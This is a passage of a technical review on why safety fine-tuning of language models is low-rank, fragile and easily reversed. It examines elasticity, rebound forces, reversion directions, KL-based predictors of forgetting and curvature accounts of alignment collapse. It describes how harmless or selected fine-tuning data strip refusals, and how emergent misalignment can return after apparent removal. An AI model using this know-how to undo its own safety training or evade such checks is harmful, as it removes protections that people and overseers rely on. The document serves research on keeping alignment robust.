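Every prompt's logits move along the same contrast, e − p, by an amount that depends on the prompt's similarity to the training prompt. In a deeper network, the neural tangent kernel replaces h · h′. Because the one-layer model is linear, the change in log-odds can't have a higher rank than the weight update, but it can have a lower one. For example, if we test the rank-two update above only on requests about weapons and fraud, the change has rank one.

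In a deep network, the change in logits can also have a higher rank than the update that causes it. Suppose a rank-one update adds s to one activation, and two later units output s and max(0, s − 1), each feeding a different token's logit. For three prompts with s = 1, 2 and 3, the logits change by (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). These changes aren't multiples of one another, so the rank-one update has produced a rank-two change in the logits.

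An exact tilt gives the rank of the log-probability change without any reference to the weights. Its alignment delta is r(x, y)/β minus a constant for each prompt x. If the reward only favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, we can write it as

r(x, y) = a(x) b(y)

where a is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and b is +1 for refusals and −1 for answers. The change in log-odds then has rank one across all prompts and responses, even if the weight update behind it has full rank. A second rule, such as half-answering dual-use questions, adds a second product and can raise the rank to two.

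A claim about behaviour should therefore be based on the rank of the change in log-probabilities, measured on prompts that cover that behaviour. The rank of the weight update is useful for other purposes, such as choosing the rank of a LoRA adapter. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that a small logit change affects alignment only through its component along the contrast between aligned and non-aligned token distributions, so even some of the directions counted in the log-probability rank may change only wording.

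### Does rank grow with the variety of safety behaviours?

If a safety edit has low rank because its training examples are similar, each additional safety behaviour should add a direction to the edit, unless it shares its inputs or output error with an earlier behaviour. If the low rank comes only from the output layer or from fine-tuning in general, the number of behaviours should have little effect on the rank.

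Labunets ran the closest test, on OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct. Training on the first tokens of refusals changed activations partly along the model's refusal direction, and these changes had a low stable rank, similar to that of the model's refusal activations. In controlled fine-tuning, more varied refusal openings could raise the stable rank of the gradients and the activation changes, and refusals then depended less on any single direction. This supports the outer-product explanation, but the variety was in wording, so a higher rank can reflect more ways of saying no without any new safety behaviour.

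The theory also doesn't guarantee that variety at the output reaches earlier layers. Labunets proves that an invertible linear layer can change the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the layer's largest singular value to its smallest. With κ = 3, ten layers could change it by a factor of up to 3.5 billion. Labunets therefore measured the changes between layers directly and found that the increases in stable rank carried back through the late layers.

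Different kinds of refusal use partly different directions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared the direction for refusing harmful requests with the direction for refusing requests about the model itself in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The two were about 75° apart, so 93% of the second direction's squared length was perpendicular to the first. Removing either direction mainly reduced the corresponding kind of refusal.

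Joad and colleagues found that their 11 refusal directions all had similar effects when added to the activations. They also found a core of internal features shared across the kinds of refusal, and other features specific to each kind. We would expect both shared and specific features if all refusals make compliance less likely but differ in what replaces it. The number of directions needn't match the number of behaviours, however. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found up to five dimensions within ordinary safety refusals.

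These three studies examined finished models. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) instead measured how safety fine-tuning changed a model's activations. The change was approximately low-rank, and its strongest direction predicted refusals well in later layers. Several perpendicular directions also predicted refusals. The effective rank was highest around the 20th layer, but the analysis doesn't show whether teaching the model more behaviours would have raised it.

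Studies of weight updates offer only indirect evidence. Perin and colleagues' Llama models needed more directions after alignment on the larger preference dataset. That dataset may have taught more behaviours, but it also meant more training. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* succeeded with rank 1, but its training data taught only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests, so the result doesn't show whether teaching more behaviours requires a higher rank.

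A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of safety behaviours, with the same number of examples and range of wording for each copy. Researchers would then compare the ranks of the log-probability changes on a fixed set of prompts and responses.

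## Why does later training undo safety behaviour?

An exact tilt can be inverted, but safety behaviour can also disappear when a developer fine-tunes a model on harmless data without trying to undo it. After Perin and colleagues trained their safety-aligned Llama model on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, it answered 52% of harmful requests. A theory of reversal has to explain why harmless data can have this effect and why a small amount of training is often enough.

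### Elasticity and the size of datasets

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that later training undoes safety behaviour because pre-training uses far more data than alignment does. They call language models elastic, meaning that a model tends to keep its pre-trained distribution (resistance) and quickly returns towards it when later training pushes against alignment (rebound).

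The argument treats a language model as a compression program. Such a program needs about −log₂ P bits to store a text of probability P, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. The theory then has three steps:

1. Arrange the responses in a dataset as a tree, with each branch weighted by how often it occurs. A model of limited size learns only the top layers of the tree.
2. Merging several datasets averages their branch weights in proportion to the datasets' sizes.
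3. Let D₁ be the pre-training data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller later dataset. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both D₁ and D₂ less well, but compression of D₂ deteriorates about |D₁|/|D₂| times as fast.

Ji and colleagues compare the pre-training and alignment datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weaker spring stretches further. In their formula, later training changes the KL divergence between the model and each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. With 1,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, later training would therefore do about 1,000 times as much damage to alignment as to what the model learned in pre-training.

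The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. One, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation, is that response frequencies in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. For example, if the datasets share no responses, adding D₃ lowers the log-probability of every response in D₁ and D₂ by the same amount, because it only increases the average's denominator. The large ratio then disappears, so it doesn't follow from compression alone.

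A second problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, while developers train on one dataset after another. Suppose 1% of responses to harmful requests are refusals in the pre-training data and 99% are in the alignment data, and the pre-training data contain 1,000 times as many responses to harmful requests. The weighted average refusal rate is 1.1%. Real alignment produces a far higher rate because recent training has much more influence than its share of the data would suggest. For the same reason, we can't predict how much a later dataset will undo from the sizes of the datasets alone.

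### Resistance and rebound experiments

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on general instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved each model after every third of the training. They then trained earlier checkpoints on text generated by later ones, and later checkpoints on text generated by earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, training loss was lower when later checkpoints were trained on earlier checkpoints' text. The gap was sometimes large (0.227 against 0.323 for Llama-3-8B on general instructions) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama-2-7B on truthful answers).

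These losses are hard to interpret because the two directions use different texts. The lowest loss a model can reach on a text depends on how predictable the text is. If earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable responses, going backwards would look easier even without any resistance.

In the rebound experiments, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were first trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models with less positive training. The decline slowed after the initial fall. The reversed ranking is better evidence for rebound than the faster fall, which isn't surprising from a higher starting point.

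Rebound also grew with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones had a steeper initial fall, then a flatter decline. Three checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern as its pre-training data grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. This agrees with the theory's emphasis on the amount of pre-training, although all these models are small by present standards.

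The opposing data in these experiments asked directly for the opposite behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for elasticity during harmless fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, chosen for having the largest gradients, for having gradients close to the median size, or at random. They then measured each model's KL divergence to its pre-trained and aligned versions, and how often adversarial requests succeeded:

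| Model | Examples | Successful requests | KL, pre-trained | KL, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| | Median gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Before fine-tuning, 2.1% of harmful requests succeeded on the Qwen model and 3.2% on the Llama model. Fine-tuning on examples with large gradients damaged safety behaviour the most and left both models closest to their pre-trained versions, as we would expect from elasticity.

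However, distance from the pre-trained model is a poor measure of lost safety. The most damaged Qwen model was closer to its pre-trained version than to its aligned one, yet more than 80% of adversarial requests still failed. Many of the examples with large gradients had very short target answers, whereas the aligned models usually give long ones, so part of the movement may have been a change of format. Evidence from the weights is also weak, because the gradients of the most damaging examples pointed only slightly more along the line between the aligned and pre-trained weights than other gradients did, and only in the final layer.

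### How a logit change affects the aligned share

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* starts from a different quantity, the share of a model's responses that count as aligned. We can derive its main formula for responses of one token. Let s be the aligned share, a the model's distribution over aligned responses and b its distribution over the others, each adding up to one. The output distribution is then

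p = s a + (1 − s) b

Now add a small change δ to the logits:

1. The probability of response i changes by pᵢ(δᵢ − p · δ), where p · δ is the average logit change.
2. Summing over the aligned responses gives Δs = s(a · δ) − s(p · δ).
3. Replacing p with s a + (1 − s) b and collecting terms gives

Δs = s(1 − s) (a − b) · δ

Only the part of δ along the contrast a − b matters. The factor s(1 − s) scales its effect, and is largest when half the responses are aligned and small when nearly none or nearly all are.

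If refusals and half-answers count as aligned in the three-response example, the aligned share s is 0.50 in the reference model and 0.96 in the trained model. Adding 0.1 to the logit for compliance lowers s by 0.025 in the reference model but by only 0.004 in the trained model, although the log-odds of an aligned response, ln[s/(1 − s)], fall by 0.1 in both. A measured safety rate can therefore stay high during the first steps of harmful training and then drop quickly, even if every step changes the log-odds by the same amount.

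For longer responses, the same formula applies to each token. The share s becomes the probability that a response with a given beginning will turn out aligned, and a and b become the next-token distributions of responses that will and won't turn out aligned. The total change is the sum of the changes at each position, averaged over the beginnings the model produces.

### Rebound and driving forces

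In SFT, the logit change depends on the gap between the training data and the model's own predictions. If t is the distribution in the training data and η the learning rate, the simplest case is δ = η(t − p). The general case multiplies this gap by the neural tangent kernel, which spreads the change to other prompts. Inserting the simple version into the formula gives

Δs = η s(1 − s) [(a − b) · t − (a − b) · p]

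*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* calls the first term in the brackets the driving force. It's positive when the training data resemble the model's aligned responses more than its non-aligned ones. The second term, including its minus sign, is the rebound force. Since no response is both aligned and non-aligned, it simplifies to

rebound force = −s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ bᵢ²

The sums of squares measure how narrow the two distributions are. A distribution concentrated on one response has a sum of 1, and one spread equally over ten has a sum of 0.1. Suppose 90% of a model's responses are aligned, and its non-aligned responses are spread equally over ten options. The rebound force is −0.89 if the model has only one way of refusing, and −0.08 if it has ten equally common refusals. Safety training should therefore be much easier to reverse in a model that has learned a single stock refusal.

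The force reverses when most responses are non-aligned, because the second part of the formula then dominates and makes the force positive. A model trained to behave badly should therefore be unstable too. This differs from elasticity because the formula contains no pre-training data. The rebound force is zero where s Σ aᵢ² equals (1 − s) Σ bᵢ², and the value of s at that point needn't be the one the model had before alignment.

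"Force" is a slightly misleading name, because the rebound term has no effect without training data. If the data match the model's own predictions (t = p), the two terms cancel and the aligned share does not change. The rebound term is the part of the training error that comes from the model's predictions.

This affects the explanation of why harmless data can undo safety training. The paper argues that unrelated data have little driving force, so the rebound force acts almost alone. But in the general formula, both forces depend on how the model responds to the training prompts, and they largely cancel if it already answers those prompts as the data do. A more specific explanation is that narrow safety training makes the model too ready to refuse harmless prompts. Training on harmless data would then lower the probability of the stock refusal on those prompts, and the kernel would carry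 this change over to harmful prompts.

### Reversal and relearning in three models

The experiments in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, each first given a short round of training on general instructions. The safety tests excluded Qwen3-8B because its released base version already showed signs of safety training. Each stage used 8,192 examples, and every experiment had three runs.

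The first stage trained models on safe answers and the second on unsafe ones. Safety quickly returned to its starting level in the second stage, and varying the length of the first from 128 to 1,024 steps made hardly any difference. A second experiment began by training models on harmful or incorrect advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour well beyond the subject of the training data. A few steps of training on good advice removed most of this misalignment. The same pattern appeared with film reviews, whether the models learned favourable or unfavourable ones first.

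The insensitivity to training length is a problem for elasticity. Ji and colleagues found that models with more alignment training reverted faster, and they include this in their definition of rebound. The conflict may come partly from different measurements. Ji and colleagues averaged a score for how unsafe each answer was, which can keep improving after nearly every answer is safe, whereas the later experiments counted safe answers. Neither theory predicts how many steps a reversal will take.

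To test the role of narrowness, the team paired the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with four kinds of safe response:

- one fixed refusal sentence
- ten refusal sentences chosen at random
- ordinary safe responses written by another model
- the same responses rewritten in ten styles, such as playful or technical

Models trained on the more varied responses became safer in the first stage. Models trained on the narrower responses lost safety faster in the second stage, even when compared at equal safety levels, whether that stage used unsafe answers or general instructions.

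These results fit the rebound formula and are useful to developers, who can choose to vary their safety data. But they don't isolate the effect of narrowness, because a full response also contains more tokens and more reasons for refusing than a stock sentence does. The researchers ranked the datasets by how they had made them and did not measure Σ aᵢ² or the kernel, which would take too much computation for a whole language model. They say their experiments are consistent with the theory but do not measure the forces. They also tested on the training prompts, so the results may not extend to new kinds of harmful request.

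*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* similarly reports that further training easily reverses the changes made by narrow fine-tuning. It links this to the curvature of the loss in Pythia-70M, a very small model.

The team used a third stage of training to test whether reversal had erased the effects of the first. They took checkpoints whose safety rate had returned to within half a percentage point of its original value and trained them on the safe answers again. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, which the team calls the rehearsal priming effect. The effect also appeared for film reviews and emergent misalignment, so bad behaviour that seems to have been removed can come back quickly too.

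One explanation from the formula is that reverse training can restore the aligned share s without restoring the distributions a and b. Suppose a model originally gives a certain refusal in 10% of its aligned responses, and training raises this to 50%. Later training may make aligned responses rare again without changing that 50%. In the simple version of the formula, retraining on the same refusal then starts with five times the original driving force.

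Log-probabilities support this account. In Gemma-2-2B after reversal, the tokens of the safe training answers were still on average about 26% more probable than under the base model when the first stage had lasted 128 steps, and about 40% more probable when it had lasted 1,024. Some of this increase could come from the second stage, which used the same prompts, but that would not easily explain why it grew with the length of the first stage. Two models with the same safety rate can therefore have different output distributions, and the difference can affect how they respond to further training.

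### A direction of reversion

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), Poppi and Lukas look for the effect of training history in a model's activations. They suggest that long early training creates a dominant set of behaviours, and that alignment moves the model only a short way from it. Later fine-tuning would then tend to move the model back, whatever the new data contain.

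One study defines a reversion direction from the model's training history and compares it with the change in activations during harmless fine-tuning. The cosine between the two was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 at both step 20 and step 100. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the change's squared length that lies along the reversion direction, which was 18% after the first update and 42% at the two later steps. In all 24 measurements, the cosine was above the 99th percentile for random directions.

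Random directions are a lenient comparison, because activation changes usually concentrate in a few directions anyway. An intervention provides stronger evidence. When Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along the reversion direction, the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss on the new task. Movement along this direction therefore seems to help cause the reversal.

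However, the blocked models moved somewhat the opposite way along this direction, with a final cosine of −0.21, and this may account for part of the gain in safety. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that this is the only safety direction or that they have observed the dominant set of behaviours itself.

With this result, elasticity has a direction that researchers can calculate and block. But the direction depends on one model's history, so researchers have to find it again for each model, and knowing it doesn't let a developer predict which datasets will push the model along it.

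### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose a predictor of forgetting in general (the loss of earlier abilities during new training) that is meant to work for any model and dataset. The predictor is the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, KL(original‖fine-tuned). It is measured on prompts from the new task, so it requires no data from earlier tasks.

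They first tested it on a small image network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and clothing. Further training taught the network only whether digits were odd or even, and the team measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained, using a quadratic fit:

| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖fine-tuned) | 96% |
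| KL(fine-tuned‖original) | 93% |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 80% |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Euclidean change in activations | 55% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

Neither the rank nor the sparsity of the weight change was a useful predictor. Rank didn't help because every method produced full-rank updates. Mukherjee and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning leaves most weights almost unchanged, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity in their own experiments came from a low-precision number format that rounds small updates away. With a more precise format, the sparsity vanished and performance was the same.

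In the odd-or-even task, many labellings of the digits count as correct. In an experiment that goes beyond correlation, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labelling with the smallest KL divergence from the original network. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which caused less than ordinary SFT. They also prove, under idealised conditions, that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model. This is a projection, like the one that gave the closest model with an 80% refusal rate.

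The relationship was weaker in language models. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use. The tests of earlier abilities covered knowledge, truthfulness, common sense, programming and following instructions, but not refusals.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, did include two safety datasets among their tests of forgetting. They also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct show why. "Forgetting" here is the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points:

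| Training method | KL, knowledge questions | Forgetting | KL, arithmetic puzzles | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896 | 19.5 |
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 | 847 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 35 | 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting on both tasks. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence had less forgetting on each task. Divergence also didn't predict forgetting across tasks. A divergence of 35 on arithmetic puzzles came with almost no forgetting, while a divergence of 3 on knowledge questions came with a drop of 14 points.

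Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on responses from the current model. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their experiments, and SFT also caused much less forgetting when they collected new responses from the model before each pass through the data. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) adds to the doubts about KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting, because the correlation between the two was moderately positive on one dataset but often negative on another, although each figure came from only six models.

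How well a penalty prevents forgetting depends partly on which prompts it covers. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found severe forgetting when a model learned several tasks in turn by reinforcement learning. It notes that the usual KL penalty covers only prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting is a change in output on prompts from earlier tasks. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty on earlier data prevents forgetting better than training on those data again. *CFA* (2026) also finds, in models that process images and text, that forgetting tracks changes in output rather than the size of the weight change. It penalises divergence from the original model on a fixed set of inputs without meaningful content, so it needs no old data.

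KL divergence measured on harmful requests guarantees a limit on how much safety behaviour can change, rather than just correlating with the change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any behaviour can change by at most √(KL/2). If later training causes an average divergence of 0.02 nats on a set of harmful requests, the refusal rate on that set can't change by more than 10 percentage points. A small divergence on mathematics problems doesn't limit the change in refusals of harmful requests.

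Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that models with identical outputs can behave differently after a single further update. Tests of outputs alone therefore can't guarantee that a safety behaviour will survive later training.

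## Does curvature in weight space predict which fine-tuning damages safety?

KL divergence on harmful requests limits how much safety behaviour can change, but a developer can measure it only after fine-tuning. Several papers try to estimate it beforehand from curvature, meaning how quickly the output distribution on harmful requests changes as the weights move in a given direction. Curvature explains why two updates of the same length can do very different amounts of damage. There is much less evidence that it predicts which datasets will produce damaging updates.

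### An ellipsoid of safe updates

Let δ be the weight change from fine-tuning and F the Fisher information matrix of the aligned model, averaged over harmful requests. For small δ, the KL divergence from the aligned model to the fine-tuned one is half the update's squared Fisher length:

safety loss ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

A step of length 0.1 adds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats along a direction with curvature 100, but only 0.00005 nats along a direction with curvature 0.01.

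Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), call an update safe if its predicted loss is at most ε. The safe updates fill an ellipsoid around the aligned weights, with half-width √(2ε/λ) along a principal direction with curvature λ. A divergence of 0.02 nats can change the refusal rate by at most 10 percentage points. With ε set to that value, the half-width is 0.02 where the curvature is 100 and 2 where it is 0.01.

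The ellipsoid also determines how to learn a new task within a safety budget. If g is the direction in which the task improves fastest, the best small update is proportional to F⁻¹g, which divides each component of g by its curvature. If g has equal components in the two directions above, this update moves 10,000 times as far in the flat direction as in the sharp one. Batra and colleagues derive a formula for the task performance that a developer must give up to stay inside the ellipsoid, and a quadratic law for repeated updates. By the loss formula, ten identical updates increase the loss 100 times as much as one update does, compared with only ten times as much for ten updates at right angles to one another under F.

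In tests on LLaMA-3-8B with 30 tasks, the formula explained 99.1% of the variation in measured safety loss. A version that takes less compute, because it keeps only the diagonal of F, matched the full matrix less closely (R² = 0.887). These results strongly support the quadratic formula, but it needs δ as an input, which a developer knows only after training. Predicting damage from a dataset therefore also requires predicting where that dataset will move the weights.

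Some methods avoid this problem by controlling δ. *PLATE* (2026) applies the same quadratic argument to forgetting in general and recommends training only in directions where the old task's loss has low curvature. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) uses Fisher information to penalise LoRA updates along alignment-sensitive directions.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

A random update should almost never damage safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that a random step of length η in a model with n weights has an expected safety loss of about

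η² × (sum of all curvatures) / 2n

Suppose a model has 3 billion weights, 1,000 directions with curvature 100 and no curvature elsewhere. A random step of length 0.1 then produces a change of about 0.00000017 nats, roughly 3 million times smaller than the change from an equally long step along one of those 1,000 directions.

Training on harmless data is not random, and it can remove refusals within a few steps. Springer and colleagues explain this with the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts:

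1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions contain nearly all the curvature of the safety behaviour, and each has a curvature of at least λ.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient, g, is nearly perpendicular to these sensitive directions.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As training proceeds, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the part of Hg in those directions has a Fisher length of at least γ.

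Let t be the training time, meaning the learning rate times the number of steps. The predicted loss follows in three steps:

1. With small steps, the weights follow dθ/dt = −g(θ), so the total movement is −tg + ½t²Hg + …
2. The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The drift there comes from the second term and has a Fisher length of at least ½γt².
3. The safety loss is half the squared Fisher length, so it is at least γ²t⁴/8.

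If the first gradient already overlaps with the sensitive directions, the drift grows in proportion to the training time t and the loss in proportion to t², so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 4. If only curvature moves the weights in those directions, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

We can see the mechanism with two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. Safety has curvature 100 along a and doesn't depend on b, and the fine-tuning loss is ab − b. At first, training only raises b. Once b is positive, lowering a also reduces the fine-tuning loss, so a drifts to about −½t². The table compares the safety loss, in nats, with that of another task that pushes a at a constant speed of 0.05:

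| Training time | Constant push | Curvature only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

### How much the fourth-power law establishes

The published proof has a gap. The quadratic formula for safety loss omits terms of third order in the update, so the proof's lower bound is γ²t⁴/8 minus an error of order t³. For short training times, that error can exceed the t⁴ term, since t³ is ten times t⁴ at t = 0.1. The two-weight example does not have this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. The sensitive directions may also rotate during training. The paper's correction for rotation is of the same order as the drift, so the result then holds only if the coupling outweighs the rotation.

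Springer and colleagues call safety loss inevitable under their condition and conclude that projection defences offer only temporary protection. This doesn't follow for a defence that projects every gradient. In the two-weight example, removing the gradient's a component at each step keeps a at zero, however strongly the curvature couples a to b. Such a defence could still fail if the sensitive directions rotated, but the theorem doesn't show that they rotate enough to cause this.

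The experiments don't test the exponent. Springer and colleagues measured harmfulness only after training, and did not compute Hg because it takes too much computation for a language model. We therefore don't know whether real fine-tuning satisfies the third part of the condition. Springer and colleagues cite sudden losses of refusal in earlier work as support, but a steady change in log-odds can also make a refusal rate drop suddenly. A direct test would measure KL divergence on harmful requests after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, and check whether it grows 16-fold with each doubling.

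### Tests of the overlap score

The experiments did test the other half of the theory, which claims that safety has a few sensitive directions and that harmful updates overlap with them. The team computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, used a random projection to compress each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers, and built a Fisher matrix from these. Its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, fell steeply in every layer. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients has rank at most 100, so nearly all of its 4,096 eigenvalues would be zero in any model. The steep fall among the largest eigenvalues is more informative, but the team did not compare it with the fall for ordinary text.

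For each fine-tuned model, they then compressed the weight change in the same way and computed an overlap score:

overlap score = zᵀFz

Here z is the compressed update. The score is twice the safety loss that the quadratic formula predicts for that weight matrix. A developer can compute it after training but before running any safety tests.

The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Another language model rated the harmfulness of answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5:

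| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Instructions (Alpaca), random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K), random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Instructions (Alpaca), selected 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
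| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Two of the LoRA runs on LLaMA did not make the model more harmful, although the paper states that all fine-tuning did. The model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics.

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was high for harmful answers and for bad medical and financial advice, and much lower for the summaries, mathematics and random instructions. It did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the harmless datasets. Earlier researchers had picked these 100 harmless examples because their gradients made them likely to damage safety. On LLaMA, fine-tuning on them raised harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random examples from the same dataset. Because both sets look harmless, this comparison is the closest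 to the problem the theory should solve, and the score failed on it. The score also doesn't explain why mathematics, with its low overlap, made the Qwen model almost as harmful as bad advice did.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness on either model. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights, which make the original Fisher matrix less relevant, or that the damage from LoRA depends more on curvature coupling, but they tested neither explanation. For now, the overlap score can flag some dangerous updates after full fine-tuning, but a low score is weak evidence of safety.

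### Does alignment make safety sharply curved?

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that alignment reduces curvature, whereas the instability condition places safety in sharply curved directions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse, using either 256 or about 10,000 examples, and then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. They measured curvature on 100 examples from the refusal training set and, for comparison, on 100 science questions.

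In the baseline model, curvature was more concentrated for refusals than for science. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science. But refusal training lowered the largest curvature about 100-fold in most layers. After further training on 100 harmless instructions, it fell again in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science.

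Part of this pattern may come from the measurement. Guo and colleagues used the empirical Fisher, which depends on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to each correct token's logit. This equals (1 − p)² for a token with probability p. If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, the squared gradient falls 100-fold, while the true Fisher information for a choice between two tokens, p(1 − p), falls only about fivefold. A fall in p from 0.95 to about 0.83 is enough to raise the squared gradient 11-fold. The loss of refusals could therefore have caused the sharpening, rather than the reverse, although this wouldn't explain why the middle layers became flatter.

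Low curvature at the aligned model also provides little protection against large updates. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.999 and fine-tuning lowers this to 0.5. The Fisher estimate at the aligned model, computed in the log-odds of refusal, gives a KL divergence of 0.024 nats, but the true value is 0.69 nats. An ellipsoid computed at a very confident model can therefore be far too large, and refusals can be fragile even where curvature is low.

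### Safety routing

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that this information no longer leads to a refusal. They examined this by applying the output layer to activations at each depth, which shows which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. In the fine-tuned model, scores for refusal tokens still rose through the later layers, but scores for compliance tokens rose higher.

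The paper then replaces the fine-tuned model's activation at the start of its response with the aligned model's. Doing this after the last layer restored 96.9% of the difference in preference between refusal and compliance. The paper treats this as evidence that the last layer causes the change. But only a normalisation step and the output layer come after the last layer, so copying the final activation should restore nearly the whole difference wherever in the model the change began.

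The ease of restoring safety is somewhat better evidence that useful structure remains. After training on 100 harmless instructions, ten safety examples were enough to eliminate unsafe answers, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting each response with a refusal phrase also cut unsafe answers, from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most refusal training. But Qi and colleagues had found that the same kind of opening makes even a base model refuse, so this drop doesn't show that earlier safety training survived.

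The study also tested whether harmless data damage safety because their gradients conflict with it. On the Llama models, the 100 examples with the least conflict still led to 53–55% unsafe answers under one ranking method and 62–71% under another, compared with 63–83% for random examples. Avoiding an initial conflict didn't preserve refusals, as the instability condition predicts. But neither ranking measured overlap with the Fisher directions, so this is only indirect support for curvature coupling.

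Training that seeks flat regions of the loss should help if sharpness matters. Guo and colleagues tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which trains a model to keep its loss low when the weights move slightly. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from models that had learned about 10,000 refusals:

| Model | Fine-tuning | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
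| Llama | Full | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| | ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 |
| | LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen | Full | 67.5 | 57.6 |
| | ASAM | 24.5 | 34.2 |
| | LoRA | 2.5 | 16.7 |

ASAM reduced the damage, but LoRA, which doesn't seek flat regions, reduced it much more. Both methods protected safety less well after more training.

### The narrow safety basin

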